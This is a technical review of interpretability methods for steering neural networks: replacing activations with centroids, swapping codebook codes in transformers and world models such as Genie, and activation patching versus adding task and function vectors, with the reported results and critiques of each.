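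In the same data, the sharpest change when interpolating between real activations usually came between 30% and 70% of the way. Giglemiani and colleagues suggest that the model treats the mixture as the original activation before that range and as the target after it. If interpolation towards a centroid works similarly, moving a small part of the way will have little effect, and moving more than 70% of the way will have nearly the same effect as full replacement.

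### Whether plateaus match clusters

A plateau is a natural target for replacement only if it coincides with the cluster whose centroid the researcher uses. Finlayson and colleagues came closest to testing this. They rotated activations and measured how quickly the output of several layers changed. Slow change marks a basin, and a peak in the rate of change marks a barrier between basins. They found basins for English, Chinese and Greek in the plane defined by the English–Chinese and English–Greek steering vectors. The predicted next token changed from English to Chinese as an activation crossed from the English basin to the Chinese one.

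The groups, centroids and basins matched in this case, but Finlayson and colleagues chose the groups in advance rather than finding them with an algorithm. The three languages also use different scripts. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* distinguishes boundaries that come from learning a category from those that reflect the format of the input, and a change of script could produce a format boundary even in a network with no concept of language.

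Barriers also appeared between most randomly chosen pairs of real activations, but not between synthetic pairs with similar statistics. Two English activations can therefore share a basin in the plane that separates languages and still have a barrier on the direct path between them. Replacing both with the English centroid could preserve the language but cross boundaries that affect the next word.

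Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that successive layers pull all prompts about a concept towards an attractor, which they estimate as the prompts' mean activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, prompts about Harry Potter, Narnia, Star Wars and The Lord of the Rings formed four clusters at layer 24. When they converted the Harry Potter mean into token scores, the top tokens included "Hogwarts", "wizard" and "London", which shows that the centroid carries the topic. They did not push activations away from the mean to see whether they returned, so the results do not show where the cluster's edge is or whether the output is constant inside it. Some concepts had several attractors. English, for example, formed two when the sentences came from datasets with different styles.

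Plateaus probably don't always match the clusters that algorithms find. The narrow, token-based clusters that Shafran and colleagues found in Gemma would probably separate "mist" from "dust", which Janiak and colleagues place in one stable region. A broad cluster, such as one for film genres, would contain many prompts with different likely next words, and these prompts probably lie on different plateaus.

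A centroid may also be too far from the activation it replaces. In the GPT-2 experiments of Giglemiani and colleagues, two real activations were about 40 units apart on average, and the output changed fastest about 20 units along the path from one to the other. The average squared distance between two independent points is twice their average squared distance from the mean, so a typical activation was about 28 units from the overall mean. Clusters would have to account for roughly half of the variance to bring a typical activation within 20 units of its centroid. This is a crude estimate for one early layer, but it suggests that a coarse clustering could easily put the centroid beyond the plateau's edge.

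None of these studies compares plateau edges with the boundaries drawn by k-means or a similar algorithm. A direct test would interpolate between pairs of activations in the same cluster and between equally distant pairs in different clusters. If clusters and plateaus coincide, a jump should appear only between pairs in different clusters, at the point where the path crosses the cluster boundary.

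Even a perfect match would not rule out steering by addition. Small additions are ineffective on a plateau, but a large enough one can cross its edge. Finlayson and colleagues demonstrated this by asking a Llama model why the sky is blue and adding a refusal vector at only the first token of the response, strongly enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and the activations of later tokens tended to fall in the refusal basin without further steering. Plateaus also explain why the effect of addition can appear suddenly as its strength increases.

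### When a quantizer absorbs the push

In a network with a codebook, plateaus are exact, because the output can change only when a vector becomes closer to a different code.

In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) showed how discrete codes can mislead a test designed for continuous networks. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from it. One of the six types of VAE they studied, the VQ-VAE, passes the compressed version through a codebook of 512 codes before reconstruction. They varied one dimension at a time from −3 to 3 and measured causal effect strength, the average squared change in the reconstructed image.

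| Image dataset | Standard VAE | VQ-VAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 8.231 | 0.166 | 50 |
| 3DShapes | 22.848 | 9.424 | 2.4 |
| MPI3D | 4.718 | 1.678 | 2.8 |
| CelebA | 15.863 | 2.274 | 7.0 |
| SmallNORB | 3.399 | 1.819 | 1.9 |

The VQ-VAE's scores were nearly zero only on dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, although Roy and colleagues describe them as nearly zero on every dataset. On the others, the effect was smaller than in the standard VAE but still clearly present. Roy and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the quantizer absorbing small changes by returning each vector to the nearest code.

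The low score reflects the test as much as the model. Suppose that two codes lie at 0 and 10 on a line, so the boundary between them is at 5. Moving a vector anywhere between −3 and 3 selects the code at 0, so the measured effect is zero. Yet exchanging one code for the other could change the whole image. The reconstruction depends entirely on the selected codes, so they must have a large causal effect somewhere, and on dSprites the VQ-VAE reconstructed images more accurately than any of the other types.

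The range of −3 to 3 also favours the standard VAE. Training pushes that model's numbers towards a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, so the range covers almost all the values it normally uses. A VQ-VAE has no such fixed scale, so the same range may cross many code boundaries or none.

A steering vector added just before a quantizer would be erased unless it changed which code the quantizer selected, in which case the result would be a code swap. Roy and colleagues therefore propose a test that exchanges one codebook index for another and measures the effect on the output. Tamkin and colleagues had already made such swaps in language models.

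## Swapping codes in networks trained with codebooks

Tamkin and colleagues' experiments are the most direct test of replacing one code with another, but networks with discrete internal states existed long before today's language models.

### Discrete states in earlier networks

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to describe such networks as finite-state machines, which have a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. Researchers typically divided the space of hidden states with a grid or a clustering algorithm, treated each region as one state, and merged states that behaved identically. The resulting machine was a separate approximation of the network.

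Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, put the discrete states inside the network instead. They name a 1993 paper by Zeng and colleagues as the closest precursor, but that work trained recurrent networks with a finite memory from scratch, while they started from ordinary networks that could already play a game.

They first trained a small autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the hidden states. Each unit in its middle layer could only take the value −1, 0 or 1. They inserted this autoencoder into the path that carries the hidden state to the next step, and a second one into the path for visual features. Where performance dropped, they trained the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Finally, they listed the discrete states that occurred during play, recorded which followed which, and merged the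 duplicates.

For the Atari game Pong, this produced a machine with three states and ten kinds of observation, which scored 21, the same as the original network. Scores in three other games also matched or nearly matched the original network's. But in Breakout, the score fell from 773 to 423 at best. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue, and the quantized network never did. The autoencoder had reconstructed this rare but critical situation badly, although it reconstructed common ones well.

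These machines can also be used to predict what a state swap would do. In the Pong machine, the next state depends only on the current observation, so replacing the state would directly change only one action. The Bowling machine steps through a fixed sequence whatever is on the screen, so replacing its state would move it to another point in the sequence and change everything after that. Koul and colleagues did not test these predictions, because they used the machines to understand the networks rather than to control them.

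The other precursor is the vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE), used in the image tests above, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017. Training moves its codes and its encoder's output vectors towards each other, so that less information is lost when a code replaces a vector. The codes represent the data that the VQ-VAE compresses. Tamkin and colleagues instead put this kind of bottleneck in the hidden layers of a network that predicts text.

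### Building codebooks into a transformer

Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained transformer, insert the codebooks and train the whole network again. Let a be an activation, c₁, c₂ and so on the codes in the codebook, and k the number of closest codes whose sum replaces a. The network ranks the codes by their cosine similarity with a:

sim(a, cᵢ) = (a · cᵢ) / (‖a‖ ‖cᵢ‖)

Suppose the codes are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), and the activation is (3, 1). The cosine similarities are 0.95, 0.32 and 0.89. If k is 1, the network passes on (2, 0). An activation of (30, 10) would give the same result, because cosine similarity ignores length. If k is 2, the network passes on (2, 0) + (1, 1), which happens to equal the original activation, (3, 1). Swapping the code (1, 1) for (0, 2) would change that sum to (2, 2).

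Real codebooks are much larger, with 10,000 codes by default. Each attention head has its own codebook, which acts on the head's output before the projection that writes it to the residual stream. Each multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block has a single codebook, which acts on the output of the whole block. Tamkin and colleagues left the residual stream itself continuous because keeping it intact makes deep networks easier to train.

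The training objective has two parts:

L = L_LM + λ L_MSE

L_LM is the usual language-modelling loss, which is low when the network gives a high probability to the token that comes next. L_MSE is the mean squared difference between a codebook's input and output. Cosine similarity puts no limit on the length of the codes, so without this term they tend to grow until training becomes unstable. Tamkin and colleagues set λ to 1.

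Tamkin and colleagues also stop L_MSE from changing the activations, so it moves only the codes. This differs from a VQ-VAE, where a further loss pulls the encoder's vectors towards the codes. They found that blocking this pull was important for preserving the network's abilities.

Choosing the closest codes also makes the network harder to train. Gradient descent trains a network by calculating how slight changes to its numbers would affect the loss. A slight change in an activation usually leaves the selected codes the same, so the gradient through the selection step is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator avoids this problem by computing gradients as if the selection step had passed the activation through unchanged, although the network still uses the selected codes to compute its output. The selected codes also receive gradients, but the rest of the codebook does not.

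Starting from a trained network also improved accuracy. Tamkin and colleagues' 24-layer model reached about 46% next-token accuracy when they started from a trained network, compared with 38.5% when they started from random weights.

### Swapping states in a number language

To check whether codes correspond to known features, Tamkin and colleagues generated text from a finite-state machine with 100 states, numbered 00 to 99. Each state has ten randomly chosen successors, all equally likely. A text is a path of up to 64 states written as digits, so the path 18, 00, 39 becomes 1, 8, 0, 0, 3, 9. The network reads one digit at a time, so it has to group the digits into states, identify the current state and predict the first digit of a permitted successor.

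The transformer had four layers, four attention heads per layer and 128-dimensional activations. Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences with it and measured the percentage of transitions that the machine allows. Picking states at random would give 10%.

| Codebooks | Codes per codebook | Active codes (k) | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 96.77% |
| Attention heads only | 2,000 | 1 | 96.39% |
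| Attention heads and MLPs | 10,000 | 1 | 63.65% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 2,000 | 4 | 76.32% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 20,000 | 16 | 91.53% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 20,000 | 128 | 95.82% |

They analysed the third model, which has codebooks throughout and only one active code in each. It is the easiest to interpret but the least accurate.

In the last three of the network's four MLPs, some codes became active on the second digit of a particular state. For example, code 2543 in one MLP responded to the 0 in 40. When these state codes were active, they identified the state correctly 97.1% of the time on average. The best individual neurons, set to catch the same share of cases, were right 70.5% of the time. Each of these layers has only 128 neurons, too few for every feature to have its own neuron.

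The same layers also contain the codes for a digit that follows a particular state, such as a 3 after 82. This machine has 686 such combinations. The same MLP therefore represents different things at alternate positions, so a researcher has to consider the position when choosing a replacement code.

The swap works as follows:

1. Run the network on a sequence that has reached one state, such as 40.
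2. At the last token, replace the active code in the chosen layers with the code that is active for another state, such as 17.
3. Compute the rest of the network from that point.
4. Compare the predicted next token with the prediction for state 17.

Tamkin and colleagues measured the comparison with the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q with average M, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

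where KL is the KL divergence. It is zero when the two sets are identical. They divided each value by the divergence before any swap, so 1 means that the swap had no effect and 0 means that the network now predicts exactly what it would in the other state.

On average, over 500 random pairs of states, swapping the state codes across the MLPs moved the predictions almost all the way to the new state. Swapping the codes for a state plus a digit brought the predictions even closer, making them nearly identical to the target. Swapping the codes of all the attention heads, or the code of a single MLP, had a much smaller effect.

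This is strong causal evidence because the swap changed only codes that Tamkin and colleagues had chosen by observing when each code was active, and the predictions changed as the codes' labels implied.

In the early layers, nearly every code was specific to one state or combination, but in later layers different states increasingly shared codes. The last MLP used only 247 different codes for the 100 states and 686 combinations, so some had to share. States that shared a code tended to have similar predictions for the next token. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that the network shifts from identifying the state to preparing its prediction.

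Sharing a code between states does little harm in this experiment because the test measures only the next token. If states 17 and 58 lead to almost the same prediction, a code that covers both will pass the test. A swap in the last layer is then better described as replacing a prediction than as replacing a state. A task that used the state again later could show whether the swap had also replaced the state.

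The loss of accuracy is a more serious limitation. More than a third of this network's own transitions are invalid, so even after a perfect swap it would predict transitions from the new state rather poorly. The version with 128 active codes nearly matches the original network, but Tamkin and colleagues report no swaps for it. Changing the state in that version would probably require finding and replacing many codes at once. In these experiments, networks performed better when their codebooks constrained them less, but each code then determined less of their behavior.

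### Steering the topic of a text

Tamkin and colleagues then trained two models on English text. The smaller has one layer and 21 million parameters and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by a language model. The larger has 24 layers and 410 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia articles. Both have codebooks on the attention heads, with eight active codes each.

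The larger model has codes for months, names beginning with B and units of area, among others. Some codes are active near the relevant word rather than on it. In the children's stories, a code for fighting was sometimes active on "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it, perhaps because attention can pick up the information from a neighbouring token. The Stanford AI Lab acknowledges in a plain-language summary that many of the larger model's codes look uninterpretable at a glance. The steering experiments therefore used a favourable selection of codes.

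To find codes for a topic, Tamkin and colleagues looked for those active on more than half the tokens of some text. They then read other examples and kept the codes that consistently went with the topic. During steering, they turned these codes on at every token of the prompt and of the generated text, in one of two ways:

- In partial replacement, a topic code takes the place of the active code that is least similar to the activation. If a head has several topic codes, each of them replaces one of the least similar codes.
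- In full replacement, eight copies of one topic code take the place of all eight active codes in that head.

They counted a text as a success if it contained a keyword for the topic. The table shows their results for the Wikipedia model. The last column, calculated from their counts of codes and heads, gives the share of active codes that partial replacement changed in the affected heads.

| Topic | No steering | Partial replacement | Full replacement | Topic codes | Heads | Share replaced in partial |
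|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% | 18 | 4 | 56% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% | 18 | 8 | 28% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% | 12 | 5 | 30% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% | 17 | 11 | 19% |

Full replacement was much more effective for every topic, even though it changed codes in at most 11 of the model's 384 attention heads. Tamkin and colleagues call the partial condition "one code", but it changed more than half the active codes in the heads used for video games, which may partly explain why it worked best on that topic. It worked worst on songs, where it changed the smallest share of active codes.

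The number of copies acts as a kind of steering strength, because each copy pushes the head's output towards the topic and leaves less of the original. With k above 1, the user still has to choose how many copies to use, in this case from one to eight. Replacing all eight codes with copies of one also gives the head an output it could never produce by itself, because a codebook always selects eight different codes.

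All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests 40 texts for each condition. With so few texts, the increases for films and songs under partial replacement could easily be due to chance, but the effects of full replacement are far too large for that.

For the children's stories, Tamkin and colleagues report results only for partial replacement. It worked more consistently there, perhaps because the model has a single layer, so no later attention heads can bring the old topic back.

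| Topic | No steering | Partial replacement | Topic codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon | 2.5% | 65.0% | 8 |
| Slide | 2.5% | 95.0% | 12 |
| Friend | 42.5% | 75.0% | 9 |
| Flower | 0% | 90.0% | 8 |
| Fire | 2.5% | 100% | 16 |
| Baby | 0% | 90.0% | 15 |
| Princess | 40.0% | 87.5% | 14 |

The topic codes were on at every token, but the topic often appeared only many words later, where it suited the story. In one example, a girl goes out to explore before she sees a dragon. This suggests that the codes changed what the text was about without forcing a particular word at each step. The unedited parts of the network still determined what made sense at each point.

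Keyword matching detects mentions of a topic but doesn't measure the quality of the text. The only keyword for video games was "game", which could also appear in an article about baseball, and "castle" counted as a match for princesses. One story steered towards fire is mainly about a boy who feels like a fireman and whose mother makes him soup. The word "fireman" alone would be enough for a match.

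Tamkin and colleagues say in their main text that the topics enter in a largely natural way, but they call the steered children's stories in a longer list "often incoherent". In one, a big cake wants to escape and explore the world, and asks his mother for help. The small model's unsteered stories read better, but the paper doesn't measure the fluency of either, so how much steering reduces it is unknown. The experiments show that topic codes have a causal effect, but they don't test whether replacing codes controls a model better than adding a steering vector.

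In the version published at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, Tamkin and colleagues report that activating codes could also change the gender of pronouns. Changing pronouns is harder than changing the topic, because a pronoun has to fit a particular place in a sentence.

### What the codebooks cost

Any accuracy lost by using a codebook is lost even when no one swaps a code. The next table gives next-token accuracy for the two language models after training on the same texts.

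| Model | Wikipedia articles | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| No codebooks | 50.52% | 59.27% |
| Attention heads, k = 8 | 46.68% | 57.91% |
| Attention heads, k = 64 | 48.44% | – |
| MLPs, k = 100 | 42.47% | 59.47% |
| MLPs split into 16 parts, k = 64 for each | 48.46% | – |

The codebooks used for topic steering lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy by 3.84 percentage points. This was about as harmful as making the model 60% smaller, since an ordinary model with 160 million parameters reached 46.75%. On the much simpler children's stories, accuracy fell by only 1.36 points, and codebooks on the MLPs did not reduce it at all.

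Tamkin and colleagues recovered about half of the loss on Wikipedia by allowing 64 active codes per head. But replacing one code in 64 is a much weaker edit than replacing one in eight. They did not report steering results for that model, so it is unclear how much control would remain.

Comparing each activation with thousands of codes also slows the model down. The 410-million-parameter model generated 14.8 tokens per second without codebooks and 4.6 with them. A library for fast similarity search raised the speed with codebooks to 7.2 tokens per second, still less than half the original speed.

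In *Self-Ablating Transformers*, Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025) criticise codebook features for this slowdown and for changing the architecture so much that the models no longer work with existing software. They also object that Tamkin and colleagues mostly judged interpretability by eye. This objection is fair for the codes of the Wikipedia model, but less so for the number language, where the true states were known. Ferrao and colleagues instead let only a few components be active during training and remove the restriction afterwards. The finished model runs at normal speed, but it has no codes to swap because it has no codebook.

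### Choosing codes in Genie

Codes can also be designed as controls for users. In *Genie*, Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024) trained a world model, which predicts how an environment will change, on 30,000 hours of video from platform games. Given a single picture, Genie generates a playable game frame by frame, and the player chooses one of eight codes for each new frame.

The videos weren't labelled with the buttons that the original players pressed, so Bruce and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE to discover the actions. Its encoder receives the frames so far and the next one, and summarises the change with one of eight codes. The decoder receives only the earlier frames and the code, and predicts the next frame. Because it already has the earlier frames, the code is most useful when it conveys what changes. After training, Bruce and colleagues discard the encoder and decoder but keep the codebook,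 and the player picks the code instead of the encoder.

They measured controllability by comparing two versions of a generated video. One used the codes that the encoder inferred from a real video, and the other used random codes. Their score is

ΔPSNR = PSNR(x, x̂) − PSNR(x, x̂′)

where x is the real frame, x̂ is the frame generated with the inferred codes and x̂′ is the one generated with random codes. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, is a measure of image similarity in decibels, and higher values mean a closer match. Bruce and colleagues calculated the score at the fourth frame.

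| Training videos | Actions inferred from raw images | Actions inferred from image codes |
|---|---|---|
| Platform games | 1.91 | 1.33 |
| Robot arms | 2.07 | 1.65 |

These numbers come from test models with 1 to 2.5 billion parameters, not from the final model with 11 billion. A score of 1.91 decibels means the random codes made the squared error about 55% larger. Inferring the actions from images already quantized with another codebook lowered the score, which suggests that this quantization had removed some information about movement.

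This comparison is effectively a code swap, since the starting picture stays the same and random codes replace the inferred ones. But ΔPSNR shows only that the codes affect the output, so a code that filled the screen with noise would also score well. Other tests give evidence that the codes do what a player intends. When Bruce and colleagues started from three different pictures of a robot arm and chose the same code five times, the arm moved in the same direction each time. One code moved it down, another up and a third left.

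Genie: Generative Interactive Environments also used the model's encoder to label expert play with codes in CoinRun, a game the model had almost certainly not seen, and trained an agent to predict those codes. A fixed dictionary then translated each code into a real button. The dictionary was built from only 200 expert examples, yet the agent solved as many levels as one trained on the experts' real actions. The dictionary does not depend on what is on the screen, so this could work only if each code meant much the same thing in different situations.

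Genie adds the chosen code to the representation of the frames. Other world models commonly append the action as extra numbers, but Bruce and colleagues found that addition gave better control. Choosing a code in Genie is therefore additive steering with eight vectors to choose from. Swapping codes changes the action and leaves the context in place because training separated the two. A cluster centroid in an ordinary language model has not been separated from context in this way.

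### Discrete codes in 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have used codebooks in several kinds of network, but they seem to find and describe codes more often than they swap them. *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) does swap codes, in a world model that, like Genie, represents images as codes. Replacing every predicted code with the one farthest from it in the codebook changed the image significantly, whereas using the nearest one did not. The codebook's geometry therefore reflects appearance to some extent, and a slightly wrong code may do little harm. The test did not target a particular feature, such as an object or its colour, so it provides little evidence about precise control.

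Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, trained a codebook on the activations of existing language models. Their system replaces activations from a lower layer with codes and uses these, together with some of the original information, to reconstruct a higher layer. To test a code, they found the word that contributed most to the model's decision, looked up its code and deleted that code's direction v from the representation x of the whole sentence:

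x becomes x − (x · v / ‖v‖²) v

They put no other code in its place. They gave the edited representation to a separate classifier trained to predict the same labels, rather than running the language model on it.

For film reviews in the RoBERTa model, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 87% to 6%. Garg and colleagues present such drops as evidence that the codes capture important concepts. But a classifier with no information would be right about half the time, since the only possible answers are positive and negative. An accuracy of 6% means that the deletion reversed most of the answers, so information about sentiment must have remained in some form. In the larger Llama and Qwen models, the same edit reduced accuracy on film reviews by 13% and 30%. These results show that the directions affect a classifier's answers, but not that swapping one code for another would change what the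 language model writes.

A codebook can also be used only to read a model's activations. In *Probing the Latent World*, Liu (2026) attached an eight-code codebook to V-JEPA 2, a model that learns about video by predicting missing parts, and left the model unchanged. Swapping these codes would not affect V-JEPA 2, because the model does not use them. The distribution of codes differed only slightly between kinds of action. Knowing the code gave at most 0.117 bits of information about which of two kinds of action a video showed. Liu concludes that the actions share a common core and differ by degrees rather than by sharp boundaries, which fits poorly with the idea that each feature has its own region. However, eight codes may have been too few to reveal finer clusters.

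In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) added codes to a language model's vocabulary. They turned written reasoning into images, compressed the images into sequences drawn from 10,000 codes, and trained the model to produce such a sequence before answering. On school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model got 63.3% right using an average of 6.5 codes, compared with 81.2% using 127 tokens of written reasoning.

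A separate decoder translates the codes back into words. It generally recovers the right calculations but sometimes changes details, such as turning Eliza into Ethan or metres into miles. Chang and colleagues consider these errors inconsequential and describe the codes as controllable, but their main experiments only measure accuracy and translate codes. Swapping one code for another would be a natural test. If a code appears to mean "40 hours at $10", replacing it with one for "30 hours at $10" should change the final answer by $100. If the answer stayed the same, either the translation is wrong or the model doesn't rely on that step.

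## Copying an activation from another input

Swapping codes requires a network trained around a codebook. In an ordinary network, a researcher can save an activation from one input and write it over an activation from another. Interpretability researchers call this activation patching. They mostly use it to find where a network holds a piece of information, but a patch also changes the output, so they can also use it to control the network.

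### How a patch works

The donor is the input that supplies the activation, and the recipient is the input whose processing the researcher changes. A patch takes five steps:

1. Run the network on the donor and save the activation at one layer and token position.
2. Run the network on the recipient as far as the same layer.
3. Overwrite the recipient's activation at the chosen position with the saved one.
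4. Let the remaining layers compute the output.
5. Compare this output with the one the recipient gives without the patch.

The patch can be larger or smaller than one activation. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists whole layers, attention heads and individual neurons as common choices. Tamkin and colleagues compare their code swaps to interchange interventions, which can copy the whole activation or just one feature of it. In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue for copying values because most values a researcher could make up would never occur on any input.

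In the main example, the recipient prompt is "Paris is in the continent of" and the donor prompt is "Tokyo is a large city". Suppose a researcher replaces Paris's activation at a middle layer with Tokyo's, and the model answers "Asia" instead of "Europe". The activation evidently carried information about the continent. But it also holds whatever else the lower layers had gathered about Tokyo, so the same patch in "People in Paris speak" would likely produce "Japanese".

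The patch removes everything specific to Paris at the patched position, but the rest of the sentence survives because it occupies other token positions. In the earlier notation, the result is m_B + r_B, where B is the cluster of Asian cities and r_B is what distinguishes Tokyo from the average Asian city. The patched activation therefore represents Tokyo, even if the goal was a French-speaking city in Asia.

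### Overwriting with a task vector

Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model may continue with "Yellow". In 2023, two groups independently found that a single vector can take the place of the examples. One group overwrote an activation with its vector and the other added its vector to an activation, so their results allow a rough comparison of replacement and steering.

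*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) overwrites an activation in a recipient prompt with one from a donor prompt. The donor prompt contains examples of a task followed by an unrelated word, such as "Plum →". The recipient prompt is only "Corn →". The method saves the activation at the donor's last arrow, called a task vector, and writes it over the activation at the recipient's arrow, at the same layer. The donor prompt ends with an unrelated word so that the task vector contains nothing about corn.

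The experiments covered 18 tasks and seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. The table shows some of the results for LLaMA 13B, but its averages include all of them.

| Task | No examples | Task vector | Examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case to upper case | 0% | 94% | 100% |
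| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
| English to Spanish | 5% | 78% | 82% |
| French to English | 25% | 54% | 72% |
| Previous letter of the alphabet | 5% | 34% | 50% |
| Average of all 18 tasks | 15% | 79% | 87% |

Smaller models sometimes lost much more. In Pythia 2.8B, translation from English to Spanish fell from 76% with examples to 26% with the task vector, while translation from Spanish to English fell only from 82% to 76%.

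Replacement destroyed little context in this experiment because the patched position held almost none worth keeping. The word "Corn" is one position earlier, where layers above the patch can still read it through attention. Hendel and colleagues point out that any token could take the place of the recipient's arrow, since the patch overwrites it. The experiment shows that replacement can install a task, but it gives little evidence about whether replacement destroys context at a position that holds information the model needs.

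In a second experiment, Hendel and colleagues tested whether the patch could override the examples in the recipient prompt. They left examples of one task in the prompt and replaced the activation at the final arrow with the vector for another task. When the examples showed the past tense and the vector was for "-ing" forms, the model produced "-ing" forms 95% of the time. When the examples showed the next letter and the vector was for upper case, accuracy on the vector's task was 77%.

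Task vectors also cluster by task. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors for each task in LLaMA 7B, varying the examples and the unrelated word. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks. Each vector is therefore an exemplar of its task's cluster, and it differs from the others in that cluster because of the particular examples and word in its donor prompt.

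### Adding a function vector

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, started with something close to a task vector. They averaged the last token's activation over many prompts with examples of antonyms and added the average to the activation of a prompt without examples. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. They then looked for a more effective vector in the attention heads:

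1. Average each head's output over prompts with correct examples of a task.
2. Run the model on prompts whose examples have shuffled answers, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Replace one head's output with its average and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
4. Repeat this for every head and average the effect over tasks and prompts.
5. Select the heads with the largest effects and add up their average outputs for the task.

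This sum is the function vector. In GPT-J, it came from only 10 of the model's 448 heads. The method also uses replacement, to identify the heads, but the final edit adds the vector to the residual stream at the last token.

Todd and colleagues built over 40 tasks and reported detailed results for six, including antonyms, capitals and English-to-French translation. They used only questions that the model answered correctly with ten examples in the prompt, so the percentages show how much of that ability the vector recovered.

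| Model | Vector added | Shuffled examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | None | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Average activation | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J (6B) | Function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | None | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | Function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | None | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

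On 34 further tasks without examples, function vectors reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in the large Llama model.

Addition can also be repeated at every new token, unlike replacement with a fixed vector. Todd and colleagues used this to steer ordinary text. When they added the antonym vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5% without it. When they added the vector for translation into French, the model sometimes translated the rest of the sentence, not just the word.

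Function vectors can also be combined, though not reliably. Todd and colleagues took the vector for giving the capital of the first country in a list, added the vector for copying the last item, and subtracted the vector for copying the first. With the combined vector, the model gave the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% with ten examples in the prompt. The same arithmetic reached only 6% for translating the last word into French.

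### Does overwriting or adding work better?

Comparing the two papers can't settle this, because their prompts and word lists differed. That difference matters because GPT-J already got 43% of Hendel and colleagues' antonyms right without any examples. Hendel and colleagues also chose the best layer for each model, while Todd and colleagues added their vectors about a third of the way through the model's layers.

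Wang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *ELICIT*, tested both replacing the last token's activation h with a saved activation θ and adding the same θ to h at various strengths. They used 20 tasks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral, Pythia and Mamba, and also measured how much each edit worsened the prediction of ordinary Wikipedia text. Adding 2θ gave the best combination of high task accuracy and little damage to text prediction.

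Adding 2θ to h is more like replacing h than it first appears. The sum equals three times (⅓h + ⅔θ), and each layer of these models rescales the activation to a standard length before using it. The next layer therefore uses the same rescaled activation as it would if h had been interpolated two-thirds of the way to the saved activation θ. However, addition makes the residual stream longer than interpolation would, so later updates change it less. Wang and colleagues' result is good evidence for keeping part of the recipient's activation, but weaker evidence for addition itself.

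The same calculation may help explain why the average activation did so badly in GPT-J. Adding θ once is equivalent to interpolating halfway, which may leave the activation short of the region for the task. A function vector is diluted much less because it contains the output of a few relevant heads, without the large component that all activations share.

Wang and colleagues' preferred edit raised Llama's average accuracy on short prompts without examples from 10.2% to 40.9%. Putting sixteen examples in the prompt gave 54.6%, so the saved vectors recovered most of the benefit without lengthening the prompt.

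Recent work tends to add a vector rather than copy an activation. In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) define a task vector as the difference between the mean activations for the same 256 questions with and without instructions or examples. They scale the vector to the length of the activation and add it. They also split it into a part that favours all the permitted answers and a part that favours the correct one, and adjusting these two parts usually improved accuracy. Copying doesn't allow this kind of tuning, because a straight copy has no strength or proportions to adjust.

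Neither method works in every model. *Steering off Course* (2025) tested both on more models and found that results varied. In GPT-J, a few heads contributed to every task, as Todd and colleagues had reported, but in Llama 3.1 8B the important heads differed from task to task. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that function vectors and task vectors carry similar information, but reports no success with function vectors without examples in Gemma 3.

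Overwriting the activation at one position fails when the model doesn't store the task there. In *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024), patching the last position worked as well as real examples on a task that drew on the model's knowledge, if the donor prompts had at least three examples. Patching that position worked poorly on a categorisation task.

The best layer may differ as well. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that the best layers for adding function vectors cluster with those where patching starts to recover the right answer. But addition worked best earlier in every model family it lists. In Mistral, addition worked best at layer 13.2 on average, compared with layers 14 to 22 for patching. The gap was larger in the instruction-tuned Llama model, with layer 11.5 for addition and layers 24 to 32 for patching. Perhaps an added vector works only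 if many later layers remain to carry out the task, whereas a patch can also succeed late by copying an answer already computed in the donor run.

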